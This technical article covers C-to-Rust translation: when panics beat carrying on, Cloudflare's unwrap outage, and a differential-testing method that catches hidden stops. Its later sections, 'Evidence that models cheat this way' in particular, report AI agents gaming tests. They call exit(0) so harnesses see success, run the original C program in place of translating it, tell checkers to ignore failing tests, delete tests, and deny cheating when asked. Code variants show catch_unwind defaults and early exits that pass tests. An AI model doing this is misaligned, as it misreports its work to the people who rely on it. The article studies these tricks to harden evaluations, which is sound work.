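A similar mistake reached a released tool, the `sort` command in uutils coreutils, which is a Rust rewrite of the GNU command-line tools. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-35348* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the uutils version panics when it reads a list of file names that aren't valid UTF-8, whereas GNU `sort` treats names as raw bytes. A local attacker can use this to disrupt automated pipelines. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35348* (2026) rates the severity 5.5 out of 10.

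### What stopping prevents

If the program stops, a bug that could have let attackers steal data causes an interruption instead. Wallach's example is Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. The C code trusted a length supplied over the network, which let attackers read sensitive memory.

The Rust library nostr, which implements a messaging protocol, contained a related mistake in 2026. After decrypting a message, it read the first two bytes without checking that there were two. That read panics in Rust, whereas in C it could go past the end of the buffer. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0216* (2026) rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for its effect on availability and lists no effect on confidentiality or integrity. A crash is easier to recover from than a leak of keys, because an operator can restart the program.

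A panic also shows where the bug is, whereas a program that continues may fail somewhere else. The Rust encryption library sequoia-openpgp had a function that subtracted from the length of a ciphertext without checking that it was long enough. According to Wiz's *RUSTSEC-2025-0136*, a debug build panicked at the subtraction. A release build carried on with the wrapped result and still panicked, but only later, when it tried to allocate a huge block of memory.

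### When a panic is a vulnerability

The nostr and sequoia-openpgp flaws are in RustSec, a database of security advisories for Rust packages. RustSec classifies a panic that an outsider can trigger as denial of service. By December 3, 2026, its *Advisories in category 'denial-of-service'* had 31 entries from that year with a panic in the title. Many concern libraries that read data from the network, such as quinn-proto, libp2p and hickory-proto. According to an entry from March 2025, some AES functions in the cryptography library ring may panic when overflow checks are on, so turning on those checks for safety can create a way to crash the program.

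A panic can be rated as severe even when it doesn't affect confidentiality or integrity. RustSec's *Panic in libcrux-psq on decryption of malformed AES-GCM ciphertext* rates such a panic in another cryptography library 8.2 out of 10. According to OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0025* (2026), the fix was to pass the decryption error to the caller instead of panicking.

Whether such a panic matters depends largely on who controls the input. A Rust client for the PostgreSQL database can panic when the server sends a malformed value. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0180* (2026) adds that applications that connect only to a trusted database face no risk from it.

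These panics are flaws in ordinary Rust code, but a translation must also be compared with the C program it replaces. If the same input let an attacker run code in the C program, the panic is an improvement, even though it gets its own advisory. If the C program read one byte too many and never used it, the panic causes an outage that users didn't have before.

### The Cloudflare outage

The most damaging recent Rust panic happened at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. On November 18, 2025, its network began returning error pages in place of its customers' sites. Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day.

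At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database cluster. One query on that cluster listed the features, or input traits, for the model that scores each request as human or bot. The query didn't specify a database, so after the change it also returned duplicate rows from a second one, and the resulting file contained more than 200 features instead of about 60.

For performance, the proxy that handles requests reserved memory for at most 200 features. Loading the oversized file returned a `Result` containing an error, and the code called `unwrap` on that `Result`. The worker thread panicked with the message "called Result::unwrap() on an Err value", and visitors saw HTTP 5xx errors.

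The failures began at about 11:20. A new file went out every five minutes, and at first only part of the cluster had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, put an older one in place and restarted the proxy. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06. Cloudflare described the outage as its worst since 2019.

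The panic exposed the bug, but tracing the outage to the file took about two hours. The panic also triggered debugging systems that add information to uncaught errors, and these used so much processor time that they slowed the network further.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to the new one at the time, and both received the bad file. The old proxy kept serving pages but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by score turned away many real visitors, while customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

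Carrying on did less harm here. The engineers made use of this during the outage by switching two internal services to an earlier version of the proxy at 13:05, which reduced the impact. But a score of zero was still a wrong security decision, and it raised no error. If zero had meant "certainly human", the old proxy would have let every bot in.

Keeping the last valid file would have been better than either behavior. The loading code returned an error, so its caller could have rejected the new file, logged the problem and continued with the old features. The engineers eventually did much the same by hand. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks user input.

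Wallach cites the Cloudflare outage in a footnote on null pointers, where he calls `unwrap` on an empty `Option` the Rust equivalent of dereferencing one. The comparison is fair as far as consequences go, but the `unwrap` in the outage failed on a `Result`, which gave the programmer more information than a null pointer does. The case is evidence of the harm that stopping can do, but not about translation, because the account describes no C original.

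### Failure-oblivious computing

The fullest experiment on carrying on long predates Rust. *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes a C compiler that adds checks to memory accesses and lets the program continue when a check fails. The compiled program discards out-of-bounds writes and makes up a value for each invalid read.

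The made-up values run through the small integers, with 0 and 1 appearing most often. They vary because some loops end only when they find a particular value. For instance, the file manager Midnight Commander could search past the end of a buffer for a "/", and it would never stop if every made-up value were 0.

The researchers took five widely used programs with known memory errors and compiled each in three ways: normally, with checks that stop the program at the first memory error, and with checks that let it continue. The version that stops behaves much like a Rust translation that panics.

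| Program | Trigger | Version that stops | Version that continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, a mail reader | A sender field with many quoted characters | Exits while loading the mailbox | Shortens the sender in the message list only |
| Mutt, a mail reader | A folder name that grows too long when re-encoded | Exits before its interface appears | Reports that the folder doesn't exist |
| Midnight Commander | A blank line in its configuration file | Unusable until the user removes the line | Works normally |
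| Sendmail, a mail server | Waking up to check for mail | Exits during startup | Delivers mail normally |
| Apache, a web server | A web address that matches a rule with over ten captured parts | Loses one child process per bad request | Serves the correct page |

Sendmail is the best evidence that people depend on C programs whose undefined behavior does no visible harm. It made a memory error every time it woke up, and people used it anyway. A Rust translation that panicked on that error would satisfy refinement but be useless, though the first test would reveal the problem. Rinard and colleagues point out that developers could find and repair errors that happen on every run by using the version that stops.

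The errors in Pine, Mutt and Midnight Commander are more dangerous in practice because they occur only on unusual inputs, which testers can easily miss. Restarting the program doesn't help, because it reads the same mailbox or configuration file and exits again. Cloudflare's proxy had the same problem while the bad file remained in place.

Restarting works when the trigger goes away. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) observes that rebooting cures a significant fraction of failures in large internet systems, even when nobody knows the cause, and proposes restarting small parts to make recovery faster and less disruptive. Apache similarly replaced each child process that died, but the replacements took time. When Rinard and colleagues flooded the server with bad requests, the version that continued handled 5.7 times as many legitimate requests as the version that stopped.

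Continuing worked in these programs because the damage stayed small or a later check caught it. Mutt sent the mail server a truncated folder name, the server replied that no such folder existed, and Mutt already had code to handle that reply. When Sendmail received an attack message, it discarded the excess characters and then rejected the address as too long.

`mean` has no such check. If the made-up fourth element is 1, the function returns 4 instead of 5, and the caller uses the wrong result. Rinard and colleagues expect their method to suit numerical programs less well, because one error can affect much of the computation. They also warn that developers may fix fewer bugs if they know the program will keep running despite them, and suggest banning the technique during development. Their compiler can log each error, but someone has to read the log for this to help.

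Five programs, chosen because they had known errors and tested partly through the researchers' own daily use, can't show how often continuing produces a bad result. But silent errors can be serious. RustSec's list for 2026 includes a cryptography library that, on messages chosen by an attacker, either panics or computes a wrong authentication tag, which is much harder to notice than a panic.

In Rust, a translator has to write such a substitution explicitly, for example as `a.get(i).copied().unwrap_or(0)`. A reviewer can search for `unwrap_or` and `unwrap_or_default` and check whether anything after each one would detect a wrong value.

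### Returning an error from xrealloc

*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* recommends returning a `Result` instead of panicking when memory allocation fails. Its example comes from translations of the GNU command-line tools, where `xrealloc` resizes a block of memory. However, the C source shows that `xrealloc` is supposed to end the program in that case.

The tools share a source code library called gnulib, from the Free Software Foundation. In *xmalloc.c*, `xrealloc` calls the standard `realloc` and, if the result is null, calls `xalloc_die`. That function, defined in *xalloc-die.c*, prints "memory exhausted" and exits with a failure status, then calls `abort` in case the exit didn't happen. The declaration in *xalloc.h* marks `xalloc_die` for the compiler as a function that never returns.

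When an allocation fails in `xrealloc`, the C program's behavior is defined, and the program stops. A Rust translation that returns null instead is therefore wrong. TranslationGym's translation panics, so it also stops, and only its exit status and message need to change to match the C program's.

A `Result` can be correct if every function passes the error up to `main`, which then prints the message and exits with the C program's status. The program behaves the same from outside, but needs much more error-handling code. Gnulib is designed partly to avoid this. According to its manual, checking for memory exhaustion after almost every call clutters the code and can hide more serious problems, and most applications can do no better than abort with a message. Applications that need to clean up first can supply their own function, but it must not return either.

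TranslationGym's version is more clearly wrong because it also panics when the requested size is 0, although a comment in the code says it should return `None`. In Debian's *xmalloc.c*, an older version of the gnulib file, `xrealloc` may return null when the caller reduces an existing block to size 0, so a panic there would be wrong.

C2SaferRust's version returns null when the pointer is null and the size is 0. In that case the older gnulib function either returns a real block or ends the program, so returning null doesn't match it. In the current gnulib version, a null result from `realloc` always ends the program. Anyone judging these translations needs the exact gnulib version that the C program used.

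The advice to return errors suits C code that reports a failed allocation to its caller, as libcsv does.

### Choosing by setting

The following steps apply in every setting:

1. Confirm that the input really causes UB with the C program's own compiler flags and library versions. If it doesn't, the translation must match the C result.
2. Look for an error path that the C code already has, such as a return code or a "folder not found" branch, and send the UB input there.
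3. If there is none, use the default for the setting in the table below.
4. Record the choice together with an input that triggers it, so that a later tester doesn't report it as a bug.

| Setting | Default on a UB input | `mean` with n = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tool | Stop with a message and a failure status | Print "no values" and exit with status 1 |
| Server | Fail the request and keep serving | Return `Err`; the server answers with an error |
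| Library called from C | Report an error through the existing interface | Stop, and offer a second function that returns a status |
| Kernel or embedded code | Return an error or use a documented safe value | Keep the last valid mean and set a fault flag |

Stopping is usually acceptable for a command-line tool, because it serves one user and is easy to run again. It should exit with its normal error message and status, since scripts may not recognize 101, the exit status of a Rust panic. A tool that processes many files should report the bad one and go on to the next.

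In a server, one person's bad request shouldn't affect everyone else, so errors should propagate to the code that handles the request. `catch_unwind` is a reasonable backup there, but it requires a build where panics unwind. After catching a panic, the server should discard any data that the failed request may have left partly changed. RustSec describes a library in which using an element after a caught panic corrupts memory, even though the calling code is safe. Bad configuration affects every request, so the server should keep using the last valid version. If a failure affects a value that decides who gets access, the server should refuse access.

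A panic in a library called from C may end a program that the library's author has never seen. RustSec's list for November 2026 includes a flaw in Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs inside a larger application, that allowed a guest program to abort the host process. Library code should therefore catch panics before they reach C and convert them to the error codes that callers already check. `mean` has no error code. Stopping is the better default for it because it doesn't hide the failure, particularly since the C version already crashes on x86 when `n` is 0. Returning 0 would be reasonable only if the callers' code treats 0 as "no data".

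The evidence is thinnest for kernels and embedded devices, since Cloudflare's proxy and the five programs from 2004 all ran on an operating system that could restart them. Rust code built without the standard library needs its own panic handler, which isn't allowed to return. In a kernel, the handler may have to halt the whole machine, which is justified if continuing would corrupt the memory of other programs, but not for one malformed network packet. In a device, the handler should put the hardware in a safe state before it resets the processor. Someone who knows the hardware has to define that state, because a heater should probably switch off but a cooling pump should probably keep running.

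## How stopping early gets a wrong translation accepted

Whether anyone notices a wrong stop depends on the acceptance rule, and each of the five patterns below gets past a different rule. The examples are all versions of `mean`. Variant A is the plain translation. Variants B, C and D agree with it on easy inputs but stop, or hide a stop, on others.

### Panicking on anything difficult

The crudest pattern handles one easy case and panics on everything else:

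```rust
fn mean(a: &[i32], n: i32) -> i32 {
    if n == 1 { a[0] } else { unimplemented!() }
}
```

`unimplemented!()` panics with a standard message. The function contains no unsafe code and can't cause a memory error, so an evaluation that checks only for safety and runs no tests accepts it. A tool that looks only for memory errors also reports nothing, because a panic is not a memory error.

The stubs in Intel's libgit2 translation were accepted in much the same way. Arvinte and Cornelius call the stubs a symptom of a larger problem, which they consider unsolved without per-function tests. They suggest further static and dynamic checks, and inexpensive language-model judges that process functions in batches.

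One ordinary test, such as checking that [2, 4, 9] gives 5, shows that this version of `mean` is wrong. Searching the code for `unimplemented!` and `todo!` also finds the obvious cases, but it misses an `unwrap` on a value that is always `None`.

Finding no memory errors in a program is weak evidence that the rest of it works. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system in which several AI agents translate interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. The researchers put 20 known vulnerabilities back into the JavaScript interpreter mujs, translated it, and ran the original attack for each one. None of the attacks corrupted memory in the Rust version, but it passed only 170 of 218 test programs that Reboot had not been given.

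### Panicking near the undefined behavior

Variant B panics on every UB input of `mean`, which refinement permits. It also panics when it reaches a negative element:

```rust
fn mean_b(a: &[i32], n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut sum: i32 = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        let x = a[i as usize];
        assert!(x >= 0, "negative element");
        sum = sum.checked_add(x).expect("sum overflows");
    }
    sum / n
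}
```

For [2, -4, 8] and n = 3, the C function returns 2 and variant B panics. A reviewer can easily miss this because the `assert!` is next to a legitimate overflow check and looks like another safety check.

Variant B passes a sparse test suite, such as one that checks [2, 4, 9] and a few other lists of positive numbers. It also passes a test that expects a panic for n = 0. Random inputs reveal the fault quickly. If a generator picks three elements between -1000 and 1000, about seven inputs in eight contain a negative number. A narrower fault, such as a panic only when `n` is exactly 4,096, could go undetected through a very large number of random tests. Inputs that come close to overflow but are still defined in C are useful here, such as the earlier [-1, 2147483647, 1], whose partial sums all fit in an `int`.

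A translation can pass a fairly thorough test suite and still fail many other tests. Reboot translated six interpreters, and every translation passed all the tests supplied with the C program, which covered 74% to 88% of its lines. On tests that Reboot had not been given, the translations passed 62% to 92%.

Wang and colleagues also translated mujs without Reboot's usual method of adding one language feature at a time. Both translations passed all 187 supplied tests, but the one made with the usual method passed 84% of 9,853 tests from the official JavaScript suite that the C program passes, and the other passed 36%. Translations that pass all the supplied tests can therefore differ widely on other tests. These rates don't separate panics from wrong output, so they don't show how common variant B is.

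### Counting any two failures as a match

Suppose a C program takes numbers as arguments and prints their mean. If there are no arguments, or one isn't a number, it prints a usage message and exits with status 2. A careless translation leaves both checks out:

```rust
fn main() {
    let a: Vec<i32> = std::env::args()
        .skip(1)
        .map(|s| s.parse().unwrap())
        .collect();
    println!("{}", mean(&a, a.len() as i32));
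}
```

With no arguments, this program divides by zero and panics. With the argument `x`, it panics at `unwrap`. Its exit status is 101 in both cases. The pattern gets past a differential test that contains a line like this one:

```rust
let same = if c_ok && rust_ok { c_out == rust_out } else { c_ok == rust_ok };
```

The variables `c_ok` and `rust_ok` are true when the C and Rust programs exit with status 0. If both programs fail, the test counts a match, however they failed. It can therefore accept a translation that shows the user a panic message where the C program prints instructions. Comparing exact exit statuses and output reveals the difference.

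When an input triggers undefined behavior in the C program, any behavior by the Rust translation is acceptable, so a match on that input is not evidence that the translation is correct. The rule is still tempting because it often gives the right verdict on these inputs.

The rule can do more damage when an outside problem makes the C program fail. If the test machine lacks a library the program needs, or the time limit is too short, the C version fails on every input. A Rust program that only panics then matches it every time.

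Rust's documentation tests have had a similar fault. An example marked `should_panic` passed when it called `process::exit(1)`, which isn't a panic, or when the checking tool Miri stopped it for undefined behavior.

Wang and colleagues recorded each kind of failure separately when they ran their 20 attacks. In the debug build of the translation, 11 attacks ended cleanly, 3 exhausted the stack and 3 led to an exit with an error status. Of the other three, one ended in an uncaught JavaScript exception, one in an abort and one in a panic. One attack exhausted the stack in both the C and the Rust program, and the researchers recorded that vulnerability as still present. A test that treats any two failures as a match would have recorded only that the programs agreed.

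### Exiting before the assertions run

Variant D exits with status 0 wherever variant B panics:

```rust
use std::process::exit;

fn mean_d(a: &[i32], n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut sum: i32 = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        match a.get(i as usize) {
            Some(&x) if x >= 0 => {
                sum = sum.checked_add(x).unwrap_or_else(|| exit(0))
            }
            _ => exit(0),
        }
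    }
    sum.checked_div(n).unwrap_or_else(|| exit(0))
}

#[test]
fn negative_element() {
    assert_eq!(mean_d(&[2, -4, 8], 3), 2);
}
```

The test should fail, but the process exits with status 0 inside `mean_d`, so the assertion never runs. A pipeline that treats status 0 as success accepts the translation.

Rust's standard test runner allows this by default. According to *lib.rs*, the runner's source file, tests normally run inside the runner's own process. When variant D exits, it ends the runner and every test that hasn't finished. The runner never prints its final line with the numbers of passed and failed tests. A person might notice the missing line, but a script that checks only the exit status won't.

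The runner is stricter when tests are compiled so that a panic aborts the process, which `cargo test` doesn't do by default. It then runs each test in a separate process and expects status 50 for success, so a call to `process::exit(0)` counts as a failure. According to a comment in Rust's *test_result.rs*, the number isn't 0 so that the status is unambiguous. In one of Rust's own tests, a test that exits with status 123 fails with the note "got unexpected return code 123". However, `process::exit(50)` would count as a pass, so the check protects against accidental exits but not against a model that has read the runner's source.

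cargo-nextest, an alternative to `cargo test`, also runs each test in its own process. nextest's *Why process-per-test* gives several reasons, among them that the tool can end a test that hangs without killing the others. An early exit therefore can't hide failures in other tests. But each process runs an ordinary Rust test program, which returns 0 when its test passes, so variant D's exit produces the same status as a real pass. nextest will most likely list the test as passed. Anyone who relies on it can check by adding a test that only calls `process::exit(0)`.

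Some test frameworks for other languages guard against early exits. Go (2020) has a setting that turns a call to `os.Exit(0)` during a test into a panic, so that an early exit can't make the test pass. The C++ framework Catch2 can create an empty file before the tests start and delete it when they finish. According to Catch2's *X40-QuickExit.cpp* (2025), a file left behind means that the test program exited early.

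Differential testing of whole programs also reveals variant D if the tests compare output. For [2, -4, 8], the C program prints 2 and the Rust program prints nothing.

### Catching the panic and returning a default

Variant C puts variant B inside `catch_unwind` and returns 0 if it panics:

```rust
fn mean_c(a: &[i32], n: i32) -> i32 {
    std::panic::catch_unwind(|| mean_b(a, n)).unwrap_or(0)
}
```

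Variant C catches its own panic, so it passes any check that only counts panics, such as a fuzzing run that feeds the program random inputs and reports crashes. Rust's standard test runner doesn't detect the panic either, because it wraps each test in its own `catch_unwind` and bases the result on whether a panic reaches that wrapper. The panic message appears in the test's output, but the runner normally shows that output only for tests that fail.

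To reveal variant C, a test has to compare the returned value with the C result, and the inputs need some care:

| Array | n | C program | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C | Variant D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4, 9] | 3 | Returns 5 | Returns 5 | Returns 5 | Returns 5 | Returns 5 |
| [2, -4, 8] | 3 | Returns 2 | Returns 2 | Panics | Returns 0 | Exits with status 0 |
| [-3, 3] | 2 | Returns 0 | Returns 0 | Panics | Returns 0 | Exits with status 0 |
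| [2, 4, 9] | 0 | UB | Panics | Panics | Returns 0 | Exits with status 0 |

In the third row, the true mean is 0, so variant C passes even a test that compares values. Testers should prefer inputs whose correct result isn't a likely default, such as 0, -1 or an empty string. Building the program with `panic = "abort"` also reveals variant C, because the hidden panic then ends the process.

### When catch_unwind is legitimate

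A reviewer can't simply reject every translation that contains `catch_unwind`, because a library called from C needs it to keep a panic from ending the caller's program. For `mean`, a wrapper could end like this:

```rust
match std::panic::catch_unwind(|| mean(a, n)) {
    Ok(m) => { *out = m; 0 }
    Err(_) => -1,
}
```

The wrapper stores the mean through the pointer `out` and returns a separate status, so the caller can always tell a failure from a result. Variant C returns 0 for both. Rust's test runner also catches panics legitimately, to record a failed test and go on to the next one.

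A translation that stops on a defined input the C function can handle is wrong, even if a well-written wrapper reports the failure properly. For example, if the wrapper calls variant B on [2, -4, 8], it returns -1, but the C function would have given a mean of 2.

### Evidence that models cheat this way

Reward hacking means satisfying an automatic check without doing the task the check is supposed to measure. In a March 2025 OpenAI study on monitoring reasoning models, a model being trained on coding tasks learned to call `exit(0)`, which ended the run before all the unit tests had run. It also learned to raise an exception that made the framework skip tests. Both tricks worked across many tasks, so training kept rewarding them.

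In Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, the model used the same trick in Python, calling `sys.exit(0)` so that the test harness received a successful exit code. The researchers had told the model about such tricks beforehand, so the study is better evidence that training reinforces early exits than that models discover them unaided.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, measures cheating more broadly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

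The choice of model clearly matters, but the rates don't measure the share of translations that contain an early exit, because Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes much that is unrelated to tests. In one example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments closer to a translator's situation, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. A pipeline that tells the translator that passing its tests is enough for acceptance creates much the same temptation.

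Some direct evidence comes from individual incidents in C-to-Rust work. Wang and colleagues tried to translate pocketpy, a Python interpreter of about 23,000 lines, without adding features step by step. On the first attempt, instead of translating the code, the agent wrote a program that ran the original C program. Such a translation would pass any differential test, including tests of how the program stops, unless the tester removes the C program from the machine.

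On the second attempt, the agent in charge told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. The system then repeated the check with a new agent in charge, which did the same. In a separate run, on mujs, a checking agent removed 21 tests it was supposed to update. These agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and current models may behave differently.

None of these incidents involved a panic, an exit or `catch_unwind`, and no published study appears to have measured how often any of the five patterns occurs in C-to-Rust translation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. A translation benchmark could apply the same method by leaving its harness open to `process::exit(0)` and counting the translations that use it.

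### Exploits and honest mistakes

The same code can come from a model that is gaming the tests or from an ordinary mistake. A translator might write variant B after wrongly assuming that `mean` only receives counts, which can't be negative. Variant C might come from someone who thought a library should never crash its caller and didn't consider what 0 would mean.

Early exits can have innocent causes too. In the GitHub issue mentioned earlier, the test that ended the process was meant to check how a program serializes its commands, and the developer who reported the problem did not know the cause. A C program that prints its help text and calls `exit(0)` should become a Rust program that does the same. If the translator puts that call in a function that the tests use, it can stop the whole suite from reporting failures.

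It is hard to find out which it was. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals more, but in OpenAI's study, penalizing a model for writing about its cheating taught it to cheat without mentioning it. Even determining whether a model cheated can be slow. When NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed agent transcripts, it had people confirm each case, and it warns that it may still have missed some.

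Variant B panics on [2, -4, 8] where the C function returns 2, so the translation fails whatever the reason for the panic. Users lose the same service whether or not the panic was intended. A rule based on intent would also be unfair, because two identical translations could get different verdicts depending on whether their authors could give a good explanation.

The cause does affect what happens after the rejection. An honest mistake usually calls for a fix and a new test. If the model was trying to pass the tests rather than translate the C correctly, its other faults are likely to be where the tests don't reach, so the reviewer should check its remaining work with tests it has never seen. Whatever the cause, the whole suite has to run again after an early exit, because some of the tests may never have run.

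A rejected translation can also influence the next one. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. When agents share a record of past attempts, that record should therefore leave out rejected code and include only the input that failed and the correct C result.

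## Comparing C and Rust runs so that stops are judged correctly

Variant B's panic on [2, -4, 8] is a fault and its panic on n = 0 is allowed, but the two look the same in the Rust runs. To tell them apart, a tester has to check what the C program does with each input before judging the Rust run. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, did this for the released output of 11 translators that use language models. The five steps below follow that method and add checks for the hidden stops in variants C and D.

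### Step 1: state which inputs are valid

C functions often rely on conditions that their code doesn't check. The tester should first write these down, using the function's name, comments and documentation. A difference on an input that breaks a stated condition counts neither for nor against the translation. For example, Hassnain ignores differences on numeric ranges whose minimum exceeds their maximum. More than half of VERT's false alarms, described earlier, came from invalid inputs.

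`mean` has no documentation, so the tester should exclude only inputs that cause undefined behavior from the comparison. The input `n = -2` therefore stays in the test, and its correct result is 0. If a header file required `n` to be positive, the tester could drop that input.

Adding conditions after seeing the results is risky, because anyone could then excuse variant B by deciding that the elements of an array are never negative. Hassnain reports adding three exclusion rules while sorting the failures. Those rules removed only 3 of 180 candidate faults, but a team deciding whether to accept its own translation has more reason to excuse failures.

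### Step 2: label each input by running the C program

Sanitizers are compiler options that make a program check for certain errors as it runs and report any it finds. *Crustify* (2026), a paper on generating safe Rust interfaces to existing code, describes the main ones. AddressSanitizer detects accesses outside an object or after the program has freed it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects operations such as signed overflow, and ThreadSanitizer detects data races. MemorySanitizer detects reads of uninitialized memory, but it needs specially compiled copies of every library the program uses.

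For `mean`, a suitable build command is:

```
clang -g -O0 -fsanitize=address,undefined,float-cast-overflow \
      -fno-sanitize-recover=all mean.c driver.c -o mean_check
```

The last option makes the program stop at the first error. Without it, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer prints a warning and the program continues. If `mean_check` reports an error, the input is a UB input. Otherwise, the tester runs the ordinary C build and records its result.

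Hassnain's rule is stricter. An input counts as defined only if the C program passes the address and UB sanitizers under both GCC and Clang. The program must also give the same results at three optimization levels, which can reveal uninitialized reads, and with `char` signed or unsigned. If any of these runs fails or times out, Hassnain drops the input.

A few details can spoil the labels:

- The driver should allocate an array of exactly the stated length. If the three elements of [2, 4, 9] sit inside a larger buffer, AddressSanitizer has no reason to report a read of the fourth.
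- Clang has an optional check for unsigned overflow, which should stay off because unsigned overflow is defined in C.
- If the project builds with `-fwrapv`, a report of signed overflow doesn't make the input a UB input.

The expected result should come from running the C program, not from a separately written list. Hassnain tested 100 translations by AdaTrans, a tool that repairs its Rust code until the code gives a listed answer for each problem. For 7 of the problems, the C program itself doesn't give the listed answers.

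### Step 3: run the Rust program in its own process

Each input needs a fresh process, started by a parent program that contains no translated code. An early exit then ends one run instead of the whole suite, and the parent can still read the exit status or signal.

The tester also has to settle on a build profile and record its settings, including `overflow-checks` and `panic`. The profile that users will get is the natural choice. A second run with overflow checks on takes little extra effort and can show where the translation depends on wrapping.

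The profile mattered little in Hassnain's data. Hassnain reran 88 faults in the other profile (30 crashes and 58 wrong outputs in integer code), and 86 still differed from the C program. The other two were overflow panics, so the profile matters most for these panics, which are also the easiest stops to misjudge.

### Step 4: record how the run ended

The parent should record the output, the exit status, any signal, any panic that the program caught, and whether the test reached its end. A driver for `mean` can supply the last two:

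```rust
fn main() {
    std::panic::set_hook(Box::new(|info| log_panic(info)));
    let (a, n) = read_input();
    println!("{}", mean(&a, n));
    send_end_marker(read_token());
}
```

`log_panic` writes to a separate file, so it leaves a record even when `catch_unwind` intercepts the panic. The driver requests a random token from the parent only after `mean` has returned, then sends it back as the end marker. If the translation exits early, the parent never receives the marker. A translation could install its own panic hook and bypass the log, but a second run with `panic = "abort"` would turn the caught panic into a visible SIGABRT.

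Published checks have failed because they lacked such records. The translator SACTOR accepted a faulty poker program because its test printed a failure message and then exited with status 0, and the check used only the status. VERT's model checker has a similar problem. It did not reach the assertion that compares the two programs in any of the 90 recorded passes that Hassnain found.

### Step 5: judge the pair

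The first two Rust columns in the table below cover runs that return normally. "Same output" means that the return value or exit status also matches.

| C program | Same output | Different output | Panic | Abort | Early exit | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Match | Wrong result | Wrong stop | Wrong stop | Match if status and output agree, otherwise wrong stop | Hang, if a longer run confirms it |
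| Deliberate error exit | Match | Wrong result | Wrong stop | Wrong stop | Match if status and output agree, otherwise wrong stop | Hang, if a longer run confirms it |
| Deliberate abort | Missed stop | Missed stop | Match if it ends in SIGABRT, otherwise wrong stop | Match if output agrees | Wrong stop | Hang, if a longer run confirms it |
| UB | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
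| Timeout | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |

Several of these verdicts are open to dispute.

An early exit can be harmless in a whole program. For example, the c2rust version of Wallach's greeting program always ends by calling `process::exit` with the status that the C `main` would have returned. But in a test of a single function, the same call is a wrong stop whenever the C function returns, because the caller never gets a value.

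When the C program aborts on purpose and the Rust program panics, both have stopped for the same reason. With default settings, though, the Rust process ends with status 101 instead of SIGABRT, and a caller could intercept the panic and continue. The table therefore lists the panic as a wrong stop. If a project team knows that nothing depends on the signal, it can reasonably accept the panic, provided it applies that rule to every translation it compares.

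A Rust timeout may only mean that a debug build is slow, so the tester should repeat the run with a much longer limit. Hassnain recorded hangs but did not count them as faults. That is too lenient for judging availability, because a server that never answers is as useless as one that has crashed.

If the C program times out, there is no result to compare. Two timeouts are not a match, for the same reason that two failures aren't. When the C program is meant to run indefinitely, as a server is, the tester can compare the output up to the time limit and treat the Rust program as wrong if it stops before then.

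Every verdict in the UB row is the same because refinement permits any Rust outcome when the C run has undefined behavior. These outcomes can still differ greatly for users, so the harness should record the Rust outcome beside the verdict. Whoever decided whether the translation should stop or continue in these cases can then check that it does so.

The table has no column for caught panics because the returned value decides the verdict. For [-3, 3], variant C catches a panic and returns the correct 0, so the table lists a match. That case should go to a reviewer because the panic log records the panic.

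Differences that appear only on standard error also need a rule. Hassnain puts them in a separate category and doesn't count them as faults. This works for diagnostics whose wording will differ in any translation, but not for a program whose users read its results from standard error.

### Output written before the undefined behavior

"Permitted" applies only to what happens after the program reaches UB. If a version of `mean` prints each element as it adds it, the Rust output for [2, 4, 9] and n = 4 must begin with 2, 4 and 9. If it doesn't, the verdict is "wrong result".

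For each UB input, the harness should save what the C program printed before the sanitizer stopped it, and check that the Rust output starts with that text. The C library usually buffers output to a file or pipe, and a sanitizer can end the process before the buffer is written out. The driver should turn buffering off with `setvbuf`, or the saved text may be too short and the check too easy to pass.

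The saved text can also be too long. If the sanitizer misses an early error and stops at a later one, the text includes output that the C standard no longer requires. A person therefore needs to look at the C code before a mismatch on a UB input counts against the translation.

### What sanitizers miss

*Crustify* points out that sanitizers find errors only on the paths that a test executes. They also miss some errors on those paths. Hassnain had to exclude two apparent faults by hand because the sanitizers reported neither. In one, the C program read old data left on the stack. In the other, it used `atoi` to convert text to an integer, but the number was too large for an `int`.

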